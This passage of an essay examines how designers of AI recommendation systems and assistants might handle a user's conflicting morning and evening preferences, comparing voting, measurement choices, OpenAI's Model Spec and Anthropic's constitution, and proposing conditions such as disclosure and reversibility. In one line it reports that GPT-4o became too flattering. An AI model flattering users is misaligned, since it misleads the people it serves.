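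| Aggregation | Majority vote, or a rule that protects minorities | Condensing the results into 75 principles | Changing the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements |

How designers measure preferences matters most when individuals are inconsistent. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. The designers of a self-driving car could learn from how she drives, which would make the car fast, or ask her how people should drive, which would make it energy-efficient. Both methods are easy to build, and the designers could claim that either one captures her true view. They could let her choose the method, but they would still have to pick a default.

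Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The estimated rates ranged from −6%, at which future gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which future gains are worth nothing. He attributes much of this range to differences in how researchers measured the rate, so a designer could largely determine how much weight a system gives the future by choosing the measurement method.

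A public vote can make inconsistency look like disagreement. Suppose 1,000 people, all exactly like the user in the free-hour case, vote on whether the system should follow the morning or the evening preference. If 600 vote in the evening and 400 in the morning, the evening preference wins by 60% to 40%. The public appears divided even though everyone has the same preferences, and the morning preference would have won if everyone had voted at breakfast.

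A majority vote also seems the wrong way to settle how one person spends an evening. If 60% of real voters preferred to be held to their morning plans, that would be no reason to hold the other 40% to theirs. The public has a better claim to decide general rules, such as whether a service must tell users how it picks suggestions.

Organisers can also influence the result before anyone votes. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers how people might change a society's values or membership to affect what a system learns from it. A streaming service, for example, could heavily promote certain series for a year before asking its users what they want. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) conclude that combining people's views moves moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see, rather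 than removing them. Public exercises are therefore more convincing when the organisers publish the questions, the sample and the rule for combining answers.

### The developer decides and publishes its reasons

In its report on the 2025 exercise, OpenAI writes that "no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave". But OpenAI still decides what goes into the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a guide for OpenAI's own training and evaluation and as a public reference that people can use to understand, criticise and improve the company's approach. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec substantially since the first version in 2024. Anthropic also publishes the principles behind its models, and released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026.

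OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents the February 2025 version as a stronger commitment to customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom. The table compares that version with Anthropic's 2026 constitution on points relevant to conflicting preferences.

| Issue | OpenAI's Model Spec (February 2025) | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate requests | The assistant follows users' instructions, interpreted in light of their purpose, within limits set by OpenAI and by businesses that build on its models | Claude looks for what the person is asking for, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally, and for the goal behind it |
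| Long-term interests | The assistant may politely push back if a request goes against the user's best interests | Claude gives weight to the user's long-term flourishing, and avoids encouraging reliance that the user wouldn't endorse on reflection |
| Paternalism | The assistant respects the user's final decision | Claude avoids moralising, and generally favours the user's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user |

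The two companies agree on much of this. If the free-hour user asks for a series at nine, both documents support putting it on, perhaps with a mention of the novel. They differ in emphasis. OpenAI starts from the user's instructions and treats their best interests mainly as a reason to comment, while Anthropic treats long-term flourishing as part of being helpful.

The difference could matter if the user asks how to spend the hour and gives no instruction. Anthropic's emphasis on long-term flourishing might then favour the novel, if reading is better for the user in the long run. But considering what the user would endorse on reflection doesn't settle the conflict, because this user reaches different conclusions at breakfast and at night. A model that follows either document has to rely on its training to resolve the case.

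Edelman and colleagues see a general weakness in written principles. Developers rely on a language model to interpret words such as "harm" or "well-being" in situations the principles don't cover, and then have to keep correcting the results. For example, a system that moderates online posts under a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one. Edelman and colleagues want developers to represent values in a more structured way that includes the reasons behind them. They say this approach is still mostly theoretical, so it can't yet replace written rules.

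Publishing the rules lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated aims. It also gave OpenAI a standard to point to, the Model Spec, when it judged that GPT-4o had become too flattering. To publish its reasons, a company also has to work them out. But readers gain no power to change the rules, and a company can revise them when they become inconvenient. If the free-hour company announced that it always follows evening preferences because users should be free to relax, the user would know the rule but could still reasonably ask why the company gets to set it.

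### Conditions on a designer's choice

Each of these procedures leaves something for designers to decide, even if only a default or when to ask a question. Designers might have a better claim to make such choices if they disclosed them, kept them reversible and open to challenge, overrode preferences as little as possible, and had no conflicting commercial interests.

**Disclosure.** Users can't object to a rule they don't know about, so designers should disclose which preference a system favours and why. Anderson and colleagues want providers to publish what each mode aims at and how they evaluate it. A general notice in the terms of service would do little to help the free-hour user. A line under the suggestion, such as "You said at breakfast that you wanted to finish this novel," would be more useful. But disclosure doesn't amount to permission. A company that tells users it hides every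 series after nine has still removed something they want.

Users should be able to undo a designer's choice, which makes mistakes less harmful. But if the user can cancel a reading plan with one tap at nine in the evening, the system always serves the evening preference. The designer could instead delay changes until the next morning. The user could then make a plan that lasts through the evening, and anyone who turned it on by mistake would lose only one night. A longer delay would need a stronger justification. Some effects also last after a user changes a setting. If a year of suggestions has made the user lose interest in novels, turning the suggestions off won't necessarily restore it.

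**Contestability.** Contesting a rule means asking the designer to change it for everyone, whereas reversing a setting changes only one's own results. The ability to contest rules matters most when users can't opt out, as with the retirement of GPT-4o. For suggestions about how to spend an evening, a way to report a bad rule and get a reasoned reply may be enough. For decisions about who receives a kidney, people should be able to appeal to someone independent of the designer, because an appeal heard only by the designer gives them an explanation but little protection.

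**Minimal overriding.** Designers should go against as few of a user's choices as possible. The free-hour record shows that this depends on how we count. With the original schedule of 10 morning offers and 30 evening offers for each pair, the possible rankings contradict these numbers of choices:

| Ranking | Choices it contradicts, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Series, videos, reading | 20 |
| Series, reading, videos | 40 |
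| Reading, series, videos | 60 |

Counting contradicted choices favors the evening ranking only because the system made more offers in the evening, so whoever scheduled the offers has as much influence as before.

A better condition is that designers should resolve a conflict only when a decision requires it. The system would follow each preference when it applies and need a single ranking only for decisions such as the subscription. But this gives no weight to a user's sincere wish for help with reading at night. A designer could make an exception when the user asks for that help, since the user would then have authorised the system to override the conflicting preference.

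**Whoever decides should have no conflicting commercial interest.** Suppose a service earns 10 cents each evening a user watches a series and nothing when the user reads a novel. If a user who watched every evening switched to novels, the service would lose $36.50 a year, and if a million did, it would lose $36.5 million. Its judgement that people need to relax at night is therefore hard to trust, even if it is correct. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward companies for continued interaction even when less of it would be better for the user.

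This condition is more workable if it requires only that the designer not earn more by favouring one of the conflicting preferences. Almost no company could meet it if it ruled out anyone who makes money from the product. A company that charges a flat monthly fee comes closer, though it may still want users to stay subscribed. An outsider could ask whether the company would keep its rule if novels were the more profitable option. Internal records of how the company chose the rule might help answer that, which is a reason to let independent auditors see them. Removing the financial motive isn't enough by itself, as the Cologne experiment showed.

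These conditions can conflict. Longer delays make a plan more effective but harder to reverse. Following each preference at the time users hold it means overriding them less, but it can benefit a company that profits from what they choose in the evening. The free-hour system would come close to meeting all five conditions if the company charged a flat fee and let users set a reading plan at breakfast, with a stated purpose and changes that take effect the next morning. Many users would probably never open the setting, so the company would still have to choose what to suggest to them at nine. A default that they could easily notice and change would be easier to justify than one they couldn't.
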